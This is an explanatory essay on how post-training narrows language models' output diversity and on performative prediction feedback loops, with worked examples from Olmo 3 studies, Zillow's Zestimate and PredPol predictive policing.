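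*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score. Helpfulness scores were higher for answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, give or take 0.07. This is fairly good evidence that raters favor typical text, but weaker evidence of how much collapse results. The more typical of two equally correct answers may also be better in other ways, such as being clearer. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses that of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be used directly to calculate γ.

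### Where the variety disappears

If preference training were the main cause, most of the loss of diversity should occur at that stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* with Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. Two of its lines, Think and Instruct, go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. During supervised fine-tuning, Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models. Instruct started from this fine-tuned version of Think and learned from a broader mix of data.

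The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from school mathematics to stories. They measured variety by using software to turn each answer into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, then averaging the distances between the lists. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's variety.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
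| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

Think lost most of its variety before any preference training. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward model and no penalty, so the formula for the optimum can't explain that loss. Copying is a likelier explanation, since a model that learns from two narrow sources will come to write like them. Think lost 62 points of variety relative to its base model, but it may have amplified nothing relative to the worked solutions it learned from, a comparison Karouzos and colleagues did not make. The recovery in Instruct fits this explanation, as retraining on broader data brought back a median 40% of what Think had lost. DPO then removed another 23 points from Instruct, which matches the theory about preferences.

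The last stage, reinforcement learning, partly tests Sinha and colleagues' argument, because Olmo 3 uses no penalty there. During this stage, Think became slightly more varied, while Instruct lost 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Six versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of its variety on average. Collapse may be unavoidable if such training continues indefinitely, but the loss of variety over the length of these runs was mostly small.

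Word counts would have missed much of this narrowing. For story prompts, Think's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a standard scale, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An automated judge still preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Jang and colleagues measured narrowing by giving models target probabilities to match. They asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so it was not simply biased toward A. They then compared three smaller post-trained models with their base models by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. The distance averaged 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 after post-training. One of the three, Mistral, went through supervised fine-tuning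 but, according to its published description, no RLHF. In another family, OLMo-2, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44.

More training alone doesn't seem to cause the problem. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly for coding, was no worse than the base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the version trained to follow instructions reached 0.54. Jang and colleagues also calculated the difference between the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version, then added varying proportions of that difference to the base model. The distance from the target grew as they added more, and kept growing when they added 125% of the difference. This is close to a direct demonstration that instruction training causes the problem.

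The same models can often describe a distribution that they can't sample from. When asked to write out the probabilities, GPT-4o came within 0.03 of the target on average, compared with 0.52 when it gave one answer per call. This comparison is a little unfair because the prompt stated the target, so the model could copy it. A test on 100 questions from US opinion surveys avoids this problem. Researchers sometimes use chatbots in place of survey respondents, giving the model a different invented person to play in each call. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repetitions for 57% of the combinations of person and question. Its pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real survey results, but asking it once for the distribution of opinion reduced the distance to 0.22.

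### Sameness across models and authors

Different chatbots also tend to give similar answers, which makes the narrowing in each one matter more. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations and gave 100 of them to 25 models, 50 times each. On a text-similarity scale with a maximum of 1, answers from the same model averaged more than 0.8 in 79% of cases, and answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. The causes are unclear because companies don't publish their training data, but the researchers suggest shared data sources or training on text from other models.

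In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object to the baseline used in *Artificial Hivemind*. That paper compared pairs of answers to the same prompt with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2 because they share no subject. When Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Part of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question. But the original same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, so the shared question doesn't explain all of it. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the unrelated pairs only as a reference for the scale.

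The best-known example from Jiang and colleagues' study is the request for a metaphor about time. They described the answers as two groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues put nearly the same request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and many other images appeared less often. Time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so this example overstates the general problem. Neither team asked people for a metaphor about time, so it isn't known how much of the concentration comes from the models and how much from the language.

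Scientific writing from before chatbots provides a rough human baseline. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) counted words in 14 million biomedical abstracts published from 2010 on. They projected each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 to 2024 to estimate how often authors would have used it without chatbots. In 2024 "delves" appeared at 28 times its projected frequency, and "potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than projected. Combining many such words, the researchers concluded that chatbots had processed at least 10% of that year's abstracts. Covid had also changed the vocabulary, but with nouns such as "pandemic", while the new words were nearly all stylistic. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) examined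 full texts instead of abstracts and found that 89% of open-access biomedical papers had an excess of chatbot vocabulary by the end of 2025.

Slocum and colleagues cite the abstracts as support for their account of preference training. The word counts show that chatbots changed the relative frequency of words in published text, compared with a projection of word use without chatbots, but they don't show which stage of training caused the change. "Delves" also fits typicality bias poorly, since it was rare in abstracts before 2023. A small preference among raters, or a habit in the fine-tuning examples, seems a more natural explanation for its spread.

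### Models that vary too much

Post-trained models can err toward too much variety as well as too little. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide the chance that two independent answers from a model match by the chance that two people's answers match. If people split 80/20 on a question, two of them agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If a model always gives the majority answer, its answers always match, so its ratio is 1 / 0.68, or about 1.47. A model that splits 50/50 has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.68, or about 0.74, because its answers are more varied than people's.

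For longer outputs, the researchers measured similarity instead of exact agreement. They tested four small instruction-tuned models. On questions from three large surveys, three of the four models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, which indicates mode collapse. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers used as the reference. Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios toward 1 from above and below.

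This undercuts the idea that language models are narrow by nature, but it doesn't conflict with the mathematics of preference training. Skobelev and colleagues trained their models to imitate a range of human answers, whereas RLHF trains a model to produce answers that score well. Their ratio also doesn't measure which answers are common, so a model that reversed the 80/20 split would still have a perfect ratio of 1.

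In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small Qwen model to flip a coin that should land heads once in 200 tries, and the model gave heads a probability of 68%. Tails was the majority outcome, so post-training had not exaggerated the majority here. Poor sampling and mode collapse overlap, but either can occur without the other.

### When narrowing is wanted

Some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from mistakes, which post-training is meant to remove. To see how much variety was lost for other reasons, Karouzos and colleagues measured it again among correct answers only. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from wrong programs disappearing. For instructions with strict format rules, 83% remained, which means the acceptable answers had become more alike. Think also kept more variety among its correct answers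 than Instruct did, although the two were about equally narrow overall.

On GSM8K, the narrowing made the model more reliable. The base model solved 56% of the problems on a single attempt, and the Think version solved 93%. Given 16 attempts at each problem, every version solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once, so post-training had added or removed little knowledge.

Variety is useful even in mathematics when the problems are hard. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem that only coordinate methods can solve, but 60% of the preferred examples use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. At β = 0.1, the formula gives coordinates a probability of 1.7%, so a model making sixteen attempts would use them at least once only 24% of the time. A model that kept the 60/40 split would almost certainly try them. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes the same trade-off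 in training on checkable answers, which often raises accuracy on one attempt while lowering success over many.

Think lost 78% of its variety on prompts about contested values and 79% on a test of common misconceptions. The loss on misconceptions may be welcome, since many of the discarded answers were presumably false. Narrowing is hardest to justify on questions with no correct answer, such as how best to reduce income inequality. If 55% of people hold a view and a chatbot gives it in 99% of its answers, the chatbot misrepresents public opinion to its users.

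A narrow default does less harm if users can easily override it, but Dierking and colleagues found that training also made overriding harder. As they trained models toward one side of a value question, the models increasingly gave that side's answer even when instructed to argue from the other side. This was mostly because the models had stopped recognizing which answer belonged to which side. Training them on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost flexibility and largely left the default in place. A developer could therefore keep a cautious default and still let users override it.

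### Ways to restore variety

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities of the next token before the model draws one. This works poorly for long texts because unlikely tokens accumulate. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and kept getting a Dr. Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, the names varied, but some stories turned into fragments of computer code.

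Their own method, Soft Preference Learning, changes the training objective. The KL penalty does two jobs at once, rewarding variety and rewarding text that the reference model finds likely. Soft Preference Learning gives each job its own weight, α for variety and β for the reference model. (This α is unrelated to the strength of typicality bias.) The optimum becomes

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)]^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

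With equal starting probabilities and an 80/20 split, α = 0.1 gives the old odds of a million to one, α = 0.2 gives 1,024 to one, and α = 1 restores the original four to one. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, values between the two extremes worked best. Slocum and colleagues suspect that full proportionality did worse because of noise. Raters in their dataset disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably error, which amplifying the majority helps to remove. Another possible reason follows from the formula. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, a garbled sentence that is a billion times less likely than a fluent one under the reference model is penalized by a factor of only about eight, so keeping the text readable depends almost entirely on the reward model.

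GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty unchanged and add just enough reward to each good answer to cancel the reference model's preference among them. A correct solution that starts out one-fifteenth as likely as another gets an extra reward of β × ln 15, or 0.27 at β = 0.1, which makes the two equally probable. This suits mathematics and drug design, where any valid solution will do. It would be wrong for opinions, because it would give a view held by 5% of people the same share as one held by 60%.

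Users can get more varied answers from a chatbot by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one piece at a time, and it recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. The probabilities may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request to list all the answers. For up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request had a coverage score of 92.8% with GPT-4o, compared with 87.2% for Verbalized Sampling. With a small Llama model, Verbalized Sampling was ahead by about one point.

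Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem by themselves. Their evidence is that Think's answers stayed just as similar when they switched off its written reasoning. That rules out one explanation, but the experiment didn't test prompts that ask for several answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased variety. Prompting is more limited when each call must return one answer and the answers across calls must match specified proportions. In Arabi and colleagues' tests, the best method without training removed only 19% of the error. One to three hours of training on a graphics processor did much better, lowering the probability of heads for the one-in-200 coin from 68% to 4%.

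Dierking and colleagues make the proportions most explicit. In their method, stance-distribution matching, a developer specifies how often each perspective should appear in answers to contested questions, then trains the model for high reward while keeping its answers close to those shares. The developer still has to decide whether to base the shares on a national survey, the model's users or an even split.

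## Predictions that change their own outcomes

When people act on a prediction, they can change the outcome it was about, whereas a classifier can overuse the label "nurse" without changing how many nurses there are. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call predictions that affect their own outcomes performative. Their paper, *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning and gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it expects a default, which makes default more likely.

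### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

The bank's prediction is self-fulfilling, because acting on it moves the outcome toward it. In a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) contrast video recommendations with traffic forecasts. If a site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If a traffic service forecasts a clear road, drivers switch to it and fill it up, so the forecast is self-negating. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time. People with high scores are more likely to get a place in a training program, and if the program works, they find jobs sooner.

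The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions necessarily invalidate economic forecasts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. Suppose a candidate has 30% support and gains half a point for every point in a published forecast. Publishing a forecast of 30% would raise support to 45%, making the forecast wrong. A forecast of 60% would come true, since 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60, but it would double the candidate's support.

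### Changed outcomes and changed records

Some predictions change what gets recorded without changing the outcome. If a forecast sends more police to a street, the patrols may deter burglars, which changes the number of burglaries. The officers may also log offenses that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which changes only the crime data. An urn model of policing isolates this second effect. A predictive model retrained on the crime data can't separate the two effects.

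Extra records of some kinds of content don't always mislead a model. Suppose a site's predictions lead it to show some kinds of video more often, but people watch each one for as long as they would have anyway. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that the best prediction of average watch time per showing stays the same, as long as every kind of video still appears sometimes. A model that predicts total views, however, would be misled.

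### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining as a loop:

1. The developer deploys a model with settings θ.
2. People react, producing data with the distribution D(θ).
3. The developer finds the settings with the lowest average error on those data, deploys them and repeats.

A model is performatively stable if step 3 returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data its own deployment produced. The two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. For illustration, suppose one kind of coin lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points.

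| Model | Forecast of heads | Actual share of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The optimal model's forecast is too high, but the model still has the lowest error because its forecast pushes the coin further from 50/50, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A developer who minimizes error after deployment can therefore have a reason to amplify an existing bias.

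Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε × s / γ < 1

Here ε is the most the data can move when the settings change by one unit, s is the most the error's slope can change when the data move by one unit, and γ is the error's minimum curvature. For the squared error of a single predicted number, s and γ are both 2, so the condition is that changing the prediction by one unit changes the outcome by less than one unit. The proof shows that if the condition holds, retraining any two starting models produces models that are closer together than the originals, so with repeated retraining every starting model converges to the same one.

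Without the condition, retraining may never settle. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable prediction exists.

Jumps like this occur when an institution acts on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. The paper proves that a developer can still get a weaker form of stability by choosing at random among successive models, if the training method learns well enough from all the data so far. In the earlier example with the jump, training on all the data so far gives the predictions 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, which approach 1/2 as the series continues.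 Although no single model is stable, no fixed model would do noticeably better than the series on the data that the series produced.

### Why a stable model looks calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 62.5% chance happen 62.5% of the time. The stable model in the coin example is perfectly calibrated, so an auditor who compared its forecasts with the results would find no error. But under a neutral forecast the coin would have landed heads only 60% of the time, and the model's influence added the other 2.5 points.

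Retraining on more of the same data can't reveal this, because the model's predictions already match the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. Past records may not help either. If a model always gives similar people the same prediction, the records contain no similar people with different predictions to compare. Randomly varying some predictions solves this, but a bank or hospital may be unwilling to do it.

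### Feedback strength

Hardt's 2026 paper makes the size of the effect explicit by assuming that the average outcome for each item is

outcome = α × signal + β × prediction

The signal is whatever part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, such as a video's quality, and α is its weight. The feedback strength, β, is how much of the prediction returns in the outcome. (It is unrelated to the penalty weight in preference training.) If the prediction is x, retraining on the resulting data gives a new prediction of α × signal + βx. The prediction stops changing when x = α × signal + βx, which gives

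x = α / (1 − β) × signal

Plain retraining reaches this point from any start if β lies between −1 and 1. Suppose people would watch a video for one minute if the site made no predictions, and α is 1. The first model, trained on data from before deployment, predicts one minute. Later models predict the following:

| Model | β = −0.5 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
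| 2nd | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| 3rd | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.44 | 3.64 |
| 4th | 0.63 | 1.88 | 2.95 | 5.37 |
| 5th | 0.69 | 1.94 | 3.36 | 7.44 |
| 10th | 0.67 | 2.00 | 4.46 | 25.96 |
| Final value | 0.67 | 2.00 | 5.00 | none |

At β = 0.8, the model ends up predicting that people will watch for five minutes, and they do, with four of those minutes coming from the feedback. The amplification is systematic because every run moves toward the same value. The result is also very sensitive to β when feedback is strong. Raising β from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the final value to ten minutes.

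Negative feedback shrinks the signal, which can be dangerous if someone misreads the lower prediction. Suppose a patient's risk of a complication is 30% without treatment, and doctors treat patients more intensively when the predicted risk is higher. With β = −0.5, the prediction settles at 20%, and 20% of such patients have the complication. A doctor who withheld treatment because of this lower prediction would expose the patient to the original 30% risk. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier research showing that simply retraining on new data can make models worse when predictions affect outcomes, a particular concern in health care.

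Amplification also depends on whether the model's influence adds to other influences or displaces them. Hardt gives an example in which clicks depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on an item's quality. If this means α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the final prediction is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 times the quality, so nothing is amplified. But each round of retraining removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of the initial error.

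### What regularization can and can't do

When β is 1 or more, plain retraining never settles if there is any signal to amplify. Hardt's remedy is regularization, here a penalty on large predictions with weight δ. Each new prediction is then divided by 1 + δ, and retraining converges if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. The final prediction is

x = α / (1 + δ − β) × signal

With β = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the video's predicted watch time settles at 3.33 minutes instead of growing without limit. The actual watch time is 1 + 1.2 × 3.33 = 5 minutes, so the prediction stays a third too low. Setting δ equal to β would make the final prediction equal the signal, but the developer would first have to know β. Hardt shows how to estimate it from successive models.

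If only the order of the items matters, a developer can instead rescale all the predictions to the same overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the predictions' relative values then approach the signal's for any positive β, provided that β is the same for every item and the first model isn't the exact opposite of the signal.

### Equal quality, unequal feedback

Uniform feedback multiplies every signal by the same number, so the ranking stays the same, but it can change who passes a fixed cutoff. If two borrowers would default with probabilities of 4% and 6% without feedback, and β is 0.8 for both, their risks rise to 20% and 30%. A bank that rejects anyone above 10% would then reject two borrowers it would otherwise have accepted.

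Feedback that differs between items or people can change the ranking. Two videos of equal quality, with feedback strengths of 0.5 and 0.8, end at 2 and 5. If the first video were twice as good as the second, it would end at 4 and still rank below it. It would have to be more than 2.5 times as good to rank higher.

The same arithmetic applies to groups. Suppose two groups of borrowers would both default 4% of the time at the bank's ordinary interest rate, but one has less savings, so a higher rate hurts it more. If the feedback strength is 0.5 for the group with more savings and 0.8 for the group with less, their default rates end at 8% and 20%. The predictions are accurate for both groups, so checking calibration within each would reveal no problem. The 12-point gap comes entirely from how the two groups respond to the bank's decisions.

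Regularization reduces this distortion without removing it. With δ = 1, the predictions for the two equally good videos settle at 0.67 and 0.83, so one is 25% higher than the other instead of 150% higher.

Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives according to the signal. This is too strong when feedback varies between items, as Hardt acknowledges when analyzing that case, where the stable predictions need not be proportional to the signal. One of the theorems about rescaling allows some variation in feedback, but its conditions exclude two equally good items with feedback strengths of 0.5 and 0.8.

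### How realistic the assumptions are

A linear response can't hold everywhere, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Hardt shows that the same results apply if the response is linear in the logarithm of the odds. Suppose 60% of people would choose an option without the model, giving odds of 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.8, the final odds are 1.5 to the fifth power, or 7.6 to 1, and the share rises to 88%. Preference training also raises odds to a power, but for a different reason.

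Abrupt responses are a more serious problem, and rankings produce them because a tiny difference in scores can decide which item comes first. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) tested how much position matters in web search by giving 85 volunteers a browser extension that randomly swapped some search results over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%.

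In every order tested, the first result received the most clicks on average, so several different rankings were close to stable. If a search engine ranked results by raw clicks, the one that started at the top would tend to stay there. In Hardt's linear model, by contrast, the starting point never affects the final one. But clicks also depended on quality. Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put them there, so a search engine that corrected for position could recover some of the information about quality.

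Strong feedback is also harder to handle outside the linear model. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that, when feedback is strong, finding a single stable model is computationally intractable in general, even if people's responses change smoothly. Hardt's guarantees for strong feedback therefore depend on assuming a simple form of response.

The assumption that a signal exists apart from the model is harder to test. Recommendations may shape the tastes they are supposed to predict, in which case there may be no independent quality to learn from retraining. If α is 0 and β is 1, every prediction makes itself come true and the first model's errors are never corrected. Even a genuine signal isn't necessarily fair or true, because it includes everything the current model doesn't influence, such as the effects of past discrimination on borrowers' savings.

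### Feedback in the housing market

Many tests of these theories use real records but simulate how people respond. Perdomo and colleagues simulated the responses of loan applicants, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates those of students who receive extra support. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, measured actual responses to the Zestimate, the property website Zillow's estimate of a home's value. Sellers can see the estimate when they set a price, and the algorithm uses listing and sale prices to update its estimates for that home and similar ones.

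Zestimates and listing prices could be correlated without one influencing the other, because both may reflect a house's value. The researchers therefore used three 2019 updates to Zillow's algorithm that suddenly changed the estimates for most homes. They followed about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. A 1% higher Zestimate raised the listing price by 0.73%, or by 0.58% when they used only homes listed within about a month of an update. For a given listing price, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by another 0.08%.

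Fu and colleagues conclude that errors don't persist, because each step passes on less than the full change and the algorithm averages over many homes. The pandemic was a test of this, because prices became unusually high in some zip codes and unusually low in others when the US declared a national emergency in March 2020. The gaps disappeared within a few months.

This is good evidence that a single shock fades, but a bias that the algorithm repeats at every update would accumulate. If 0.73 were the feedback strength of the whole loop, a one-time error of 1% would shrink to 0.73%, then 0.53%, and eventually vanish. An algorithm that undervalued a neighborhood by 1% at every update would eventually push its estimates down by 1 / (1 − 0.73), or about 3.7%, or by about 2.4% with the lower figure of 0.58. The real loop is probably weaker, since 0.73 measures only the step from estimate to listing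 price. Averaging over similar homes would not correct the bias if the algorithm undervalued all of them.

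## Predictive policing and data gathered where the model points

Software that directs patrols can change its own future data, because many crimes enter police records only if an officer is there to see them. House sales, by contrast, are recorded whatever Zillow's estimate was. Crimes that police log because they were present are called discovered incidents, and those they log because residents reported them are called reported incidents. Patrol decisions directly affect which incidents are discovered. Most of the evidence for a runaway feedback loop comes from mathematics and simulations, while evidence from actual patrols is scarcer and more mixed.

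### How PredPol worked

Most of this research concerns PredPol, the software of a US company founded in 2012. Almost 60 US cities used it by 2015, as Jabri notes in *Algorithmic Policing* (2023). PredPol divided a city into squares 500 feet on a side and estimated a crime rate for each one from the type, place and time of past crimes. The formula came from research on earthquakes, which make further quakes nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give it as

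rate at time t = μ + Σ θω × e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)), summed over all earlier incidents in the area

Here μ is the area's background rate, tᵢ is the time of an earlier incident, θ is the expected number of further incidents that each one sets off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. For example, if θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary initially raises the estimated rate for its square by 0.02 incidents per day, and about half of that increase is gone after a week.

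The formula treats every logged incident as a crime and every crime nobody logged as if it had not happened.

At the start of each shift, officers received a map of the squares with the highest estimates and visited them when they had time between calls. In the unnamed jurisdiction that Jabri studied, the map showed 24 squares per district. As with argmax prediction, a small difference in estimates can decide the outcome, since the 25th square gets no patrols even if its estimate is almost as high as the 24th's.

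### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known criticism of PredPol is a simulation by Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?* They studied drug offenses because a national health survey offered an estimate of drug use that didn't come from the police. They applied the survey's rates to a synthetic population with the same makeup as Oakland, California. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but in police data for 2010, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

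Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. This large skew doesn't show that the algorithm added to the skew already in the records, because this part of the simulation had no feedback.

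They tested feedback separately by assuming that police would find 20% more crime in every targeted square and adding those incidents to the data for later days. Over time, the predicted crime rate in targeted squares, relative to the rest of the city, rose further above its level in the version without feedback. This is amplification in the strict sense, because the two versions differed only in the feedback. But Lum and Isaac had no field data to support the 20% figure.

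Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime, that people don't always use drugs at home and that the company used crime reports instead of arrests. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG. The Oakland records also included reports that led to no arrest, and about 65% of them concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum added that the feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates. That is correct, but the type of crime still matters. Police find most drug offenses themselves, while burglary victims usually call them, so a feedback loop based on incidents police discover should be much stronger for drugs than for the crimes PredPol predicted.

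### The urn model, step by step

Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. The recorded data are balls in an urn, red for incidents in A and black for incidents in B. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball, note its color and put it back. The officer patrols the area of that color.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
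3. If the officer finds one, add another ball of the same color.

Patrols therefore go to areas in proportion to their recorded crime, which resembles sampling and concentrates patrols less than a list of top-ranked squares would. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go.

If both areas have the same crime rate, each should get half the patrols. In the model, the share instead settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls. Starting with one ball of each color, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so in one run out of five, one area gets more than 90% of the patrols. More starting data makes the result more predictable but no more accurate. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the red area's share settles at about 62%, give or take 1.5 points, and never returns to 50%.

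This is random drift, but unlike the earlier bag of ten marbles, the urn keeps gaining balls. Each new ball changes the share of each color less, so the shares settle before either color disappears.

When crime rates differ between areas, the model systematically amplifies the difference. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols start out evenly split, 10 of every 21 crimes found are in A, or 47.6%, which is also A's true share of the crime. Once A gets 47.6% of the patrols, only 45.2% of the crimes found are there, because A now has both a lower crime rate and fewer visits. A's share of newly found crimes is always below its current share of patrols, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in this model all patrols eventually go to B.

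B's share of the patrols can take a very long time to grow. If the urn starts with ten balls of each color and follows its average path, B doesn't reach 90% of the patrols until the police have logged about 350 billion incidents. The loop works much faster if old data expire, because new incidents then make up a larger share of what remains. PredPol used a limited window of past data, and Ensign and colleagues' simulations gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day.

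They tested this version on the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379. Their estimated true rates were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents per day, so the busier area should get 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82) = 56.7% of the patrols. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days each that used only discovered incidents, the busier area's share moved toward 100%.

### What residents' reports change

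Real police databases also contain reported incidents, which arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose discovered incidents have a weight of w in the data and reported incidents a weight of 1 − w, and that residents report crime in both areas in proportion to the true rates. The busier area's patrol share, x, stops changing when it equals that area's share of newly logged incidents:

x = 3.69 × (1 − w + wx) / [3.69 × (1 − w + wx) + 2.82 × (1 − wx)]

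Solving this for different weights gives the middle column below. The last column compares the busier area with a randomly chosen one that had only 7 recorded incidents but an estimated true rate of 2.36 per day.

| Weight of discovered incidents | Patrol share of the busiest area, against the second-busiest | Patrol share of the busiest area, against the random area |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the correct share) | 56.7% | 61.0% |
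| 50% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 75% | 65.7% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reported incidents reduce the runaway effect but can't remove it. The formula supports this, but at equal weights the remaining error is only about 3 to 5 points. The loop becomes severe when nearly all the data come from patrols. For crimes that victims usually report, the urn model predicts a modest, stable overshoot.

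The researchers also simulated the PredPol algorithm, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct shares. The algorithm seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported incidents, so the urn formula may understate the problem for the real software.

### Discarding incidents to break the loop

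If police spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, they will log nine times as many incidents in A even when the crime rates are equal. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by randomly discarding discovered incidents before the model sees them. They drop 90% of those from A and 10% of those from B. More generally, if A gets a share x of the patrols, the number of incidents that survive is proportional to

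- x × (crime rate in A) × (1 − x) for A
- (1 − x) × (crime rate in B) × x for B

Both lines contain x × (1 − x), so their ratio equals the ratio of the crime rates. Survey statisticians make a similar correction without discarding data, by giving each observation less weight the more likely they were to collect it. Reported incidents don't depend on patrols, so the method does not filter them. With this filter, the urn converged to the correct shares. PredPol's predictions also moved around the correct shares, but they remained noisy.

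The method needs some patrols to be random. If officers visit only the squares at the top of a list, the chance of a patrol elsewhere is zero, and reweighting can't recover incidents that nobody was there to log. The method also assumes that patrols don't change the amount of crime, that officers are equally good at finding crime in every area, and that residents' reports reflect true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might not work if discovered and reported incidents don't track the true rates.

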